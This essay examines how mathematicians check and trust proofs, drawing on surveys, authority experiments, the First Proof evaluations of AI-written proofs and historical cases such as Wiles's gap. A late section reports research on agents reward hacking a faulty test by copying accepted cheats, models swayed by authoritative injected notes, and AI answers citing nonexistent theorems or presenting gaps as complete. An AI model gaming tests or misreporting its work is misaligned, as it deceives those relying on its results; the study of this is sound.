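Many referees first look at who wrote the paper, and few read it straight through from the first line to the last. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that referees check papers by authors with a good record less closely, because nobody has time to check everything equally hard. But a good record counts only in the author's own area, and some authors are known for being careless. Recent PhDs have no record, so referees read their papers more strictly. One editor in Geist and colleagues' survey wrote that almost nothing needs checking if the author is well known, but insisted on a full check of good results by less familiar authors. Relying on an author's record saves time but does little to catch one kind of mistake. Another editor described difficult papers by very good mathematicians in which the theorem is something everyone believes, but the proof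 is wrong in a deep and subtle way.

Referees also compare a paper's results with what they already know. Greiffenhagen summarises Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, who typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious. A result may look suspicious because it seems too strong, or because the methods seem too weak to prove it. This is a good way to catch false theorems, but it is much less likely to catch a bad proof of a true one.

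A referee who can't see why a step follows may try it on examples. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) describes an earlier study in which eight mathematicians judged whether purported proofs were valid, often by testing doubtful statements on carefully chosen cases. One failure disproves a statement, but some doubt remains however many cases succeed. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos) mentions a standard classroom warning, the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a perfect square for any positive whole number n. The claim first fails when n is about 10²⁵.

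Mathematicians read most carefully the few places where a proof could really go wrong. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described looking for the skeleton of the argument and separating the steps that standard techniques could handle from those that seemed mysterious. Specialists often know in advance where the hard part must be, because they have tried the problem themselves. One said they would open a 70-page paper on a well-known question at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Readers also look closely at a passage that suddenly becomes vague, since the author may have been less sure of it. They may give the rest very little attention. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

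Referees seldom find outright mistakes and much more often find gaps, places where they can't see how the author got from one line to the next. Geist and colleagues use the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between gaps the author has worked through but not printed and gaps the author has never worked through. Both look the same on the page. The referee can ask the author to fill the gap, and usually the author can. Refereeing therefore tends to remove the gaps that a specialist can't fill in but leaves those where the missing argument merely seems plausible.

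Sørensen, Andersen and Johansen, in *Mathematicians writing for mathematicians*, interviewed a PhD student and his co-author, who spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft. A main purpose of the revision was to adapt the draft to its intended readers, and the finished paper let those readers switch easily between two ways of validating a proof.

Sometimes a referee can't find a mistake in a proof but doesn't believe it, and neither the referee nor the author can persuade the other. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned only from a conversation at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found an error. These doubts were not in print, so a mathematician from another field who came across the preprint could not have known about them.

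Referees in mathematical subjects seem to agree with one another more than referees in other fields. Geist and colleagues compared referees' verdicts on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mathematics journals seldom use two referees, so the researchers used conferences, one in mathematics and seven in theoretical computer science, where results are also theorems. The mathematics conference scored 0.78 and the others between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. But the referees were judging whether to accept a paper, which depends on how interesting it is as well as whether it is correct. They could also agree because they had overlooked the same error.

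### Relying on what is already in print

Mathematicians usually read published papers for different reasons than referees do. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine successful mathematicians at one American research university, and all nine said they read proofs for ideas they could use in their own work. Six said they sometimes read to find out whether a proof is correct, though some of them may have been thinking of refereeing. Two said they generally assume that a proof in a journal is right. But another said she would be "psychologically disabled" from using a theorem whose proof she couldn't follow, even if someone she respected immensely believed it.

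Larger surveys suggest that her position is unusual. In the survey of 118 American mathematicians, most of whom relied on journals to some extent, 83% said it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof in a respected journal because they trusted its author, and 67% said the quality of the journal added to their confidence. Still, 74% said they sometimes read a published proof to understand it better without checking it. Weber and colleagues found stricter attitudes among 54 mathematicians with experience as referees. Of these, 39% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a submitted proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed. This makes sense, because readers can hope that someone else has already checked a proof, and the referee may be the person they are relying on.

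The 243 mathematicians who answered Dreher and Heinze's survey had all attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany, and nearly half were full professors. On average, they put more weight on many mathematicians having checked a proof over a long time than on its publication in a refereed journal. This fits with *The role of testimony in mathematics*, which describes a demand for several expert readers.

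Dreher and Heinze also sorted the mathematicians by their pattern of answers. A minority considered a step-by-step check of the proof the only ground for accepting a theorem. The rest split almost evenly between those who put more trust in their own partial check, such as making sure of the main ideas, and those who put more trust in journals. Postdocs were overrepresented among those who trusted journals more. Full professors relied less on journals than postdocs did, perhaps because they had more experience with refereeing.

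What happens after publication may matter more than refereeing. According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, people usually discover mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and often the author is the one who finds them. One editor, listening to a PhD student explain a nearly finished thesis, realised that the result could not be true. The student's own calculations were right, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. Each successful use makes a result somewhat safer, but a paper that nobody uses does not become safer with age. But some journals refuse to publish a paper that relies on a result no journal has yet accepted, so refereeing still affects which results others can build on.

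### Thurston's account

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, gave the best-known first-person account of this system in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think carefully and critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments. He described the knowledge of a field as held by a network of people who talk to one another. Newcomers learn from them which theorems are safe to quote and roughly why they are true, often without reading the papers they cite. Some facts that everyone in a field relies on may have no written proof.

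Thurston's account explains why an editor might have to go to a party to find out what specialists think of a paper. It also suggests that a result can become less reliable when the people who understood it retire, even though the printed proof hasn't changed.

*On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes Thurston's prediction that programs for writing formally correct proofs would become part of mathematicians' normal working environment. But Thurston thought that proofs people can understand and check would remain the most important to them. He believed that the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

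### How far to believe the answers

*As Thurston Says* argues that if mathematicians differ deeply in how they work, isolated quotations from famous mathematicians reveal little about what is usual. Dreher and Heinze's survey shows that groups of mathematicians do differ about when to rely on other people. They differ less about what a proof is. For *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid, but disagreed about one argument that used pictures and one that used a computer.

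The wording of the surveys also limits what we can learn from them. Someone who takes one proof in ten on trust and someone who takes nine in ten could both truthfully say that doing so is "not uncommon". Dreher and Heinze asked under what conditions people accept a theorem, and step-by-step checking got the highest score. This shows that mathematicians would be satisfied if they had checked every step, but not how often they do so.

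Small samples can also appear to show more than they do. Weber and colleagues write that "several" of the nine interviewed mathematicians said they don't check published proofs, although the original report mentions only two. Dreher and Heinze found much more trust in journals among people who had never refereed than among experienced referees, but only seven people in their sample had never refereed. In Geist and colleagues' survey, half the editors didn't reply, and editors with strong views about refereeing may have been more likely to answer.

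Interviews and surveys also depend on mathematicians describing their own habits accurately, but a few studies observe them at work instead. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), for example, most of the nine mathematicians accepted an argument when they thought a colleague had written it but were more critical when they thought a student had.

### How mathematicians say they check AI output

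Researchers have done much less work on how mathematicians check what AI systems give them. *The Social Proof*, an essay from December 2025, draws on interviews with 30 mathematicians, from PhD students to emeritus professors. The questionnaire covered whether they had used AI and how it had gone, but not how they checked its output, so the remarks on checking came up by chance. Most who used AI gave it small jobs, such as searching the literature, typing up notes and proving technical lemmas.

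AI output needs checking even on small tasks. Thomas Leblé complained that a chatbot responds to every minor correction with a whole new text, which then needs another careful reading. Thomas Bitoun used Google's Gemini to find a reference that experts had been unable to give him, but the same answer included another reference that didn't exist. Looking for the paper quickly exposes an invented reference, but checking a lemma takes longer. Models sometimes found the key step of a proof and then dropped a term from one line to the next, a mistake that a referee who reads only the key places would miss.

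Bitoun would not accept a result just because a computer reported it as true. "It still has to make sense within my own understanding of things," he said. His position is much like that of the mathematician who couldn't use a theorem without following its proof. People who won't take a colleague's word will probably treat an AI system the same way, while those who usually rely on colleagues have to decide whether their habits still make sense.

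Answers from 2025 may already be out of date. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tracks the AI use that authors disclose in mathematics submissions and reports rapid growth. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) reports a survey of mathematics students and researchers about which parts of writing formal proofs they would hand over to AI. The survey took place in late 2025, before AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves became common.

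*From Solvers to Research* (2026) collects more recent statements by prominent mathematicians. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, recommends trying to break an AI system's argument, tracing its sources, rewriting it in one's own words and disclosing any AI use that materially affected the mathematics. Rewriting is probably the most demanding of these, because it is hard to restate a step you haven't followed. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks the results independently. Hugo Duminil-Copin, in an interview published in December 2025, found AI useful mainly for writing and transcription, which leaves much less mathematics to check. The collection was not meant to measure opinion in the profession, and people who give interviews about AI have probably thought more about checking than most mathematicians have.

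Other mathematicians use AI as the checker. Hofer (2026), in *The Mathematician Leads*, gave a model a proof from a geometry project that had already taken about two years without AI. He asked it to look for missing hypotheses, sign errors, circular reasoning and analogies used in place of arguments. The proof held up, and the model shortened several passages. This is a relatively safe way to use AI, because Hofer already understood the proof and could judge any objection. A false alarm would waste some time, and a missed error would leave him no worse off unless the clean report made him less careful.

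Letting AI systems both write and approve a proof is riskier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript on a conjecture from 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, another OpenAI tool, reviewed it. OSVerify, a separate AI checking system, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. The OpenAI reviewers may have missed these errors because models from the same company tend to share mistakes. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released after an internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision.

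Some mathematicians doubt that they could ever rely on unchecked AI papers as they rely on colleagues' papers. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are completely correct. The essay argues that a mathematician would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. Mathematicians already use human papers despite their mistakes, so a 1% error rate can't be the whole problem. They would also lose the ability to guess which papers are doubtful. If the system marked ten of the 100 as uncertain and the bad paper were always among them, a reader could use the other 90 without checking. The essay's own solution is formal proof, provided that readers learn to read formal statements well enough to confirm what they mean.

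The essay also quotes Kevin Buzzard, who is less motivated to read an AI-generated paper properly because its writer merely "believed that what they are writing is plausible". Refereeing depends on people being willing to spend days on somebody else's argument. Some of the cues that help them decide where to spend that time work better than others on AI proofs.

| Cue | How it works when an AI system wrote the proof |
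|---|---|
| The author's record | Weaker, because success on easier problems may not carry over to hard ones |
| Agreement with known results | As well as before |
| Whether the methods are strong enough | As well as before |
| The key step | Still the best place to start, but routine lines need reading too |
| A sudden change in the writing | Much weaker, because the prose is smooth throughout |
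| Use by other mathematicians | As well as before, but more results compete for the same users |

Referees may also take longer to find the key step in an AI system's proof. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* cites complaints that AI proofs are hard to interpret and "not written for humans". It compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and found that they were more likely to diverge when the propositions needed more complex proofs. A referee who knows where a person would have put the difficult step may therefore have to search for it, and the search is likely to be hardest in the proofs that most need checking.

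## Experiments on how authority and AI labels affect judgement

Mathematicians may not know how much an author's name sways them, so researchers have tested this by showing people the same argument with and without the name. They have run similar experiments on how people judge work when its author admits using AI, and on how AI systems respond to authority and to one another.

### The same argument with and without a famous name

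*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments. The first involved 190 research mathematicians at British and Australian universities and 194 undergraduates. Each person read three arguments on a website and rated each from 0 (not persuaded) to 100 (totally persuaded). For each argument, the website randomly chose whether to reveal the source.

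One argument, by the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, was that a million sevens in a row should turn up somewhere in π because its digits seem to behave like random digits. Gowers didn't present this as a proof. Another was a picture that J. E. Littlewood, a famous analyst and number theorist, considered a sufficient proof of a theorem about repeatedly applying a function. The last was a textbook proof that the nth prime number can't exceed a certain size. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos then repeated the experiment with 71 mathematicians in the United States, replacing the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya, and again with 214 mathematicians and the original arguments. The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings, first without the source and then with it.

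| Argument | 190 mathematicians | 71 mathematicians | 214 mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers on the digits of π | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Littlewood's picture | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Textbook proof about primes | 82 → 80 | | 90 → 84 |
| Pólya's proof | | 79 → 79 | |

Naming Gowers or Littlewood raised the average by 10 to 24 points, but naming the source of a proof didn't raise it. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that a name matters only when readers still have doubts after reading the argument. The undergraduates' responses fit this explanation, because they seem to have already made up their minds about Littlewood's picture. Many commented that a picture is not a proof, and adding his name didn't raise their average.

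The finding about proofs is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 60 people rated Pólya's proof, too few to detect a difference of less than about 15 points. The textbook proof had almost 380 ratings, which make a gain of more than about seven points unlikely. But both proofs were short, and most readers found them convincing without a famous name attached. A 200-page proof would leave readers with far more doubt, so by the same explanation, a famous name should matter more there.

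Being swayed by a name can be reasonable. One participant assumed that a reputable mathematician would mention any evidence against the conjecture. But the 214 mathematicians were asked to use only the information in the argument, and the names of Gowers and Littlewood still added 11 or 12 points, so telling readers to ignore who wrote something evidently doesn't work very well.

Readers may still treat a proof differently if they think a student wrote it, as most of the mathematicians in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* did. This is consistent with the result for Pólya's proof, because a reader will probably assume that a colleague who skips a step could fill it in, whereas a student may not have noticed the gap.

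Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, found that a picture persuaded mathematicians more when a passage of text described it. An AI system can write such a passage for a bad argument as easily as for a good one.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos cite studies of the empirical sciences in which authors' names and affiliations influenced reviewers in psychology and economics but not in medicine. They speculate that medicine's strict guidelines for reporting studies leave reviewers less uncertain and therefore less likely to rely on an author's name.

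### Careful readers who disagree

Experts can reach different verdicts on the same proof even when no author is named. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

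The difference in confidence makes sense, because someone who rejects a proof can usually point to the step that fails, while someone who accepts it has only not found a bad step. But confident people aren't necessarily right, and some of the mathematicians may have differed only about how much a calculus proof can take for granted. In Weber and Czocher's study, the mathematicians who judged the unusual proofs knew that colleagues might disagree, and saw their own verdicts as depending on context.

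We can't tell from a single argument how common such disagreements are. But most mathematics papers have only one referee, so the verdict on a borderline proof may depend on which referee the editor chooses.

### Admitting that AI helped

An AI label could lower trust, much as a famous name can raise it. Schilke and Reimann, two management researchers, studied this in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), using tasks that ranged from communications and data analysis to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, who consistently had less trust in someone who admitted using AI. This happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

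Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use than when authors disclosed it themselves. Whether an author keeps more trust by disclosing therefore depends on how likely exposure is. For example, if disclosure lowered trust by 10 points and exposure lowered it by 20 (invented numbers), an author who cared only about trust would stay quiet if the chance of exposure was below one half. As AI writing becomes harder to recognise, exposure becomes less likely and authors have more reason to stay quiet.

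These experiments measured trust in the person, but a mathematician could think less of an author and still accept the proof. The researchers say, in an article on a University of Arizona site, that it's unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR, a large AI conference, which had 11,603 submissions to review in autumn 2024. An AI system commented privately on more than 20,000 reviews to help make uninformative ones more useful, and ICLR told reviewers that the comments came from AI. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. The papers' authors never saw the comments, which played no part in decisions on submissions. Because feedback was assigned at random, the trial could isolate its effect on how people review. But the feedback targeted vague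 reviews, and a clear, specific review can still be wrong about the paper.

### First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mathematics produced by AI systems stands up to specialists' scrutiny. It posed ten research questions in February 2026. The team had already answered them in its own work, with proofs of about five pages or less, but had not made the answers public. Anyone could try the questions with AI for about a week, until the team released its answers on 13 February. The attempts were not formally marked, so the results depended on what specialists said afterwards.

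OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct, but Scientific American reported that mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of them. OpenAI (2026) later accepted that its attempt at problem 2 was wrong and listed five as probably correct. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Google's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six, although experts disagreed about one of these. *RMA* (2026), which describes another AI system for research mathematics, notes that Google released no solutions to the other four.

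The two companies put forward twelve answers as probably right, and by mid-March 2026 ten or eleven of them had held up. Readers who trusted everything OpenAI posted would have been wrong much more often, since only five of its ten attempts appeared correct. OpenAI's team had also used feedback from human experts, although the rules disallowed human mathematical input. Together, AI systems had solved up to eight of the ten problems at least partially. The best public models had solved only two in the organizers' own tests, and outside groups added one more.

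The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some answers cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, and others contained a crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the team had learned from the round how difficult checking can be. Nobody who understood the terminology would make mistakes of this kind.

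In the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the AI systems themselves so that nobody could help with the mathematics. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three university programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June to judge 39 answers to ten new problems. Two or three referees judged each answer, seeing an animal's name in place of the system's. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, such as adding missing citations. "Major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to repair.

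| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, but only 17 of the 39 answers passed. Technical faults affected Momus and prevented ProofCouncil from answering one problem. ChatGPT's answers cost about $12 each, very little compared with the value of 30 specialists' time.

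At least five of the 22 failed answers stated that they were incomplete, so a reader could have set them aside quickly. Others were more misleading. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT presented its proof as complete but cited a theorem as covering every case when it covers only almost every case. The exceptions were the central difficulty, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to spot the mistake. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem.

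Many answers explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes with phrases like "standard arguments". Referees who start with the crucial step would therefore catch many of these failures. They would also have to check citations, because answers often relied on a paper that didn't contain the result they needed. On one problem, the referees debated whether to reject an answer or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. They thought the fact was probably true, but even after a lot of thought they had only some ideas for how to prove it.

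*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second round into a test for AI proof checkers. It excluded one error-prone system and every answer on which the referees disagreed, leaving 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. At least some of the disagreements were minor, such as whether a correct proof needed better wording.

First Proof probably makes checking look easier than it usually is. The human proofs were at most eight pages long, and referees could compare an AI answer with the human solution and with the other AI answers, which a referee of a new theorem can't do. The pass rates are for systems available in May 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

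The *RMA* evaluation also hid which system had written each proof and asked the experts to disregard writing style and their expectations about the source. The experiments with Gowers's name suggest that hiding the source is safer than asking people to ignore it. But the experts in both projects knew that every answer came from AI, so the results don't show whether they would have judged the same answers more leniently if a colleague had written them.

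### AI systems that judge and copy one another

If people can't read everything, AI systems will do more of the checking, so it matters whether authority sways those systems too. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested whether inserting a note that favoured a wrong answer would lead a language model away from the correct one. The model's error rate was 0.9% without a note, 6.6% with a hesitant note from another participant, and 49.9% with a confident note from the session's organiser. It reached 90.0% when the organiser's note also gave a false reason and came before the question.

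A note from a professor of the subject had about the same effect as one from the organiser, although the professor would normally be more likely to know the answer. The study tested only these two authorities, on one model in one language. Still, unlike the mathematicians, whose confidence in a short proof didn't change with the author's name, this model gave up answers it would otherwise have got right.

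*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI systems that gather sources and write reports. The systems adopted the false conclusion of misleading material 61.0% of the time when the material came from a high-authority source and 46.2% of the time when it came from a low-authority one. Format had a larger effect, with a rate of 61.0% for material that looked like a research paper and 37.5% for material that looked like a post. This makes such systems dangerous to use as checkers, because anyone can use AI to make a claim look like a paper.

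AI systems may also learn bad habits from work they are supposed to be checking or building on. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed some tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test required.

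When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

In one of the experiments, an AI referee read the agents' code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, though, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that a cheat can spread partly because it gives other agents a method that works. No honest program could pass the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed other agents how to pass it.

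The reviewer ran the same model as the agents it was checking, so a reviewer can sometimes catch cheating by agents that share its model. But this kind of cheating is fairly easy to recognise in code, unlike a subtle gap in a proof. Vaid's results suggest that when agents share notes on a long proof, catching a bad argument may not be enough to stop it spreading. Removing it from the notes as well seems prudent, although Vaid hasn't yet tested whether that stops the spread.

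Early objections reduced cheating. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that one had. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and never copied one. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. None of the agents in the large networks cheated on their second problem, so the effect didn't always last.

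### How the experiments compare with what mathematicians say

The experiments support much of what mathematicians say about themselves. Editors said that referees are more lenient with well-known authors, and a famous name did make doubtful arguments more convincing. Mathematicians rated step-by-step checking as the best reason to accept a theorem, and a name did not make short proofs more convincing when they could check the proofs themselves. Some referees said they go straight to the hardest part of a proof, which is where they would have found many of the gaps in the First Proof answers.

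The clearest disagreement is about how well mathematicians know their own habits. The results surprised many of the mathematicians who asked Inglis and Mejia-Ramos about them. Many of the experienced referees Weber and colleagues surveyed had denied that trusting an author often makes them more confident in a submitted proof. Some may be right about themselves, since average ratings don't show which individuals a name influenced. But people who tried to judge only the argument were, on average, still swayed by who wrote it.

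Mathematicians also seem to agree less than their reputation suggests. They gave similar verdicts on typical proofs in Weber and Czocher's study, but disagreed about one calculus argument and many of the First Proof answers. Those cases were probably harder to judge, and a second opinion is most useful for them.

The experiments provide little evidence about the habit editors described most often, reading a trusted author's paper less closely. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos measured how convinced people were by short arguments, but not how carefully they read them. A better test would give referees a long proof with a real mistake in it, attributed to a famous mathematician, an unknown one or an AI system, and record how long they spent on it and whether they found the mistake.

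## Cases before AI of mistaken, unread and disputed proofs

Referees check some parts of a paper closely and accept others on trust, and most later readers rely on the referees. In a few well-documented cases, a mistake got through or specialists could not finish checking. These cases show why people kept believing a result and what made them stop.

### A theorem with a part missing

According to Michael Aschbacher's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, group theorists completed the classification in the summer of 1980, when Ronald Solomon supplied the last piece. At least a thousand pages of the proof had not yet appeared in print. Aschbacher was a leading figure in the project, so outsiders had good reason to believe him.

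Some of those pages were never published. One case in Gorenstein's plan concerned the quasithin groups, which are small in a technical sense. Geoffrey Mason wrote about 800 pages on them but never finished or published the manuscript. Group theorists still called the classification a theorem. In *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, Solomon (1995) presented it as the combined result of papers published mostly between 1955 and 1983, although nobody had yet published a proof of the quasithin case. The eminent mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre said in a 2003 interview that he had argued with specialists about the missing proof for years. They told him that it was not a gap, only something nobody had written up, but he saw no difference between the two.

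Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finally proved the quasithin case in two books published in 2004, which total about 1,300 pages. Ronan, in *The Classification*, reports that they found no new quasithin groups, so the list mathematicians had been using was right.

The specialists had some grounds for confidence, because they had searched hard for further groups and had found no new exceptional ones since the mid-1970s. But this was evidence that the theorem was true, not a proof, and a number theorist who cited the classification in 1990 would probably not have known whether the specialists had a proof or only evidence. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that the proof had been "a bit controversial" even in the 1980s. He concluded that the new books closed the last gap he knew of, so the classification could count as a theorem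 for the moment. Solomon and others have been rewriting the whole proof since the 1980s. They hoped to finish by 2010, but their volumes were still appearing in the 2020s, and a formal proof followed in 2026.

### Errors that seminars missed

The experts knew about the missing part of the classification. In *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, recounted several mistakes that were more worrying. They were in and around motivic cohomology, a theory he had helped create to study the solutions of polynomial equations.

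Soon after Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The mistake left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument, did not become public until 1993, and specialists took many more years to accept it.

Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided the problem by building on a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. Several groups studied that paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on it while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

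Voevodsky concluded that the seminars had missed the error because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments they know to be correct. The seminars' members probably wanted to learn the method, and if they all passed over the lemma because it looked familiar, another seminar of the same kind would have added little assurance. Deligne had an advantage because he checked steps even when they did not look doubtful.

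The other mistake took even longer to settle. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov announced a proof that certain algebraic objects, called ∞-groupoids, could represent the shapes that topologists study. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that their main result could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the result until autumn 2013, when he accepted that it was wrong.

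Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. Simpson had constructed a counterexample but could not say where the original proof failed, so the mistake might have been in either paper. Both authors also had strong reputations by then. Other researchers quietly stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the authors. The warning on Voevodsky's *Publications* page still says only that the error "probably" lies in the proof of one lemma.

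The damage was limited because few specialists built on a theorem they had heard doubts about. People outside the field were less likely to have heard those doubts, and would have found a published proof by two well-known mathematicians and a preprint that disagreed with it. The experience persuaded Voevodsky that mathematicians needed computers to check their reasoning, and he spent much of the rest of his career on proof assistants.

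### The gap in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof at a lecture in Cambridge on 23 June 1993. Newspapers around the world reported that he had solved the problem. Few people had seen the manuscript, so even most number theorists believed the result because of his reputation and because the strategy he described made sense.

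Earlier that year, Wiles had gone through the riskiest part of the proof in detail in a lecture course at Princeton so that his colleague Nicholas Katz could check it, and Katz had found nothing wrong. After the announcement, the journal's editor divided the manuscript among six referees. Katz took the same part again, this time with Luc Illusie, and the two of them questioned Wiles all summer. Wiles could answer most of their questions quickly, but in late August one led to a step he could not justify, in a calculation that had to put an exact limit on the size of a certain group.

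Katz missed the gap as a listener and found it as a referee. A lecture continues even if some listeners haven't understood, but a referee can stay on one line until the author explains it. Katz also needed Wiles's answers to tell a real gap from a step that Wiles had just not written out.

Wiles tried to repair the calculation privately, then admitted the problem publicly in December 1993. He said, correctly, that the rest of his strategy was sound. Richard Taylor, a former student, joined him early in 1994. That September, Wiles saw that an approach he had abandoned years earlier could replace the faulty calculation. They circulated two new papers in October, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published them in May 1995. The theorem has also had a formal proof since 2026.

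This is the system at its best, but few papers get anything like six referees.

### Proofs that needed a computer

Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. In 1976 Appel and Haken announced that they had reduced the problem to fewer than 2,000 configurations of regions, and that a computer had checked them all in about 1,200 hours.

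The more serious trouble was in the part of the proof that people were supposed to check, not in the computer's part, which worried philosophers and many mathematicians. Appel and Haken had to show by hand, in hundreds of pages of diagrams and case analysis, that every map contains at least one of the configurations. Around 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Germany, checked about 40% of this part for his thesis and found a mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. Rumours that the proof had collapsed lasted for years, and Appel and Haken answered them in a 1986 article. A corrected version of the proof appeared as a book in 1989.

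In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, gave up, and decided it would be easier to find their own. Their proof, published in 1997, needed only 633 configurations. It still used a computer, but other people could rerun the programs or write new ones. The four also wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of the part of Appel and Haken's proof that was meant to be checked by hand. By then the theorem had been in textbooks for two decades. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, which covered both the programs and the human argument.

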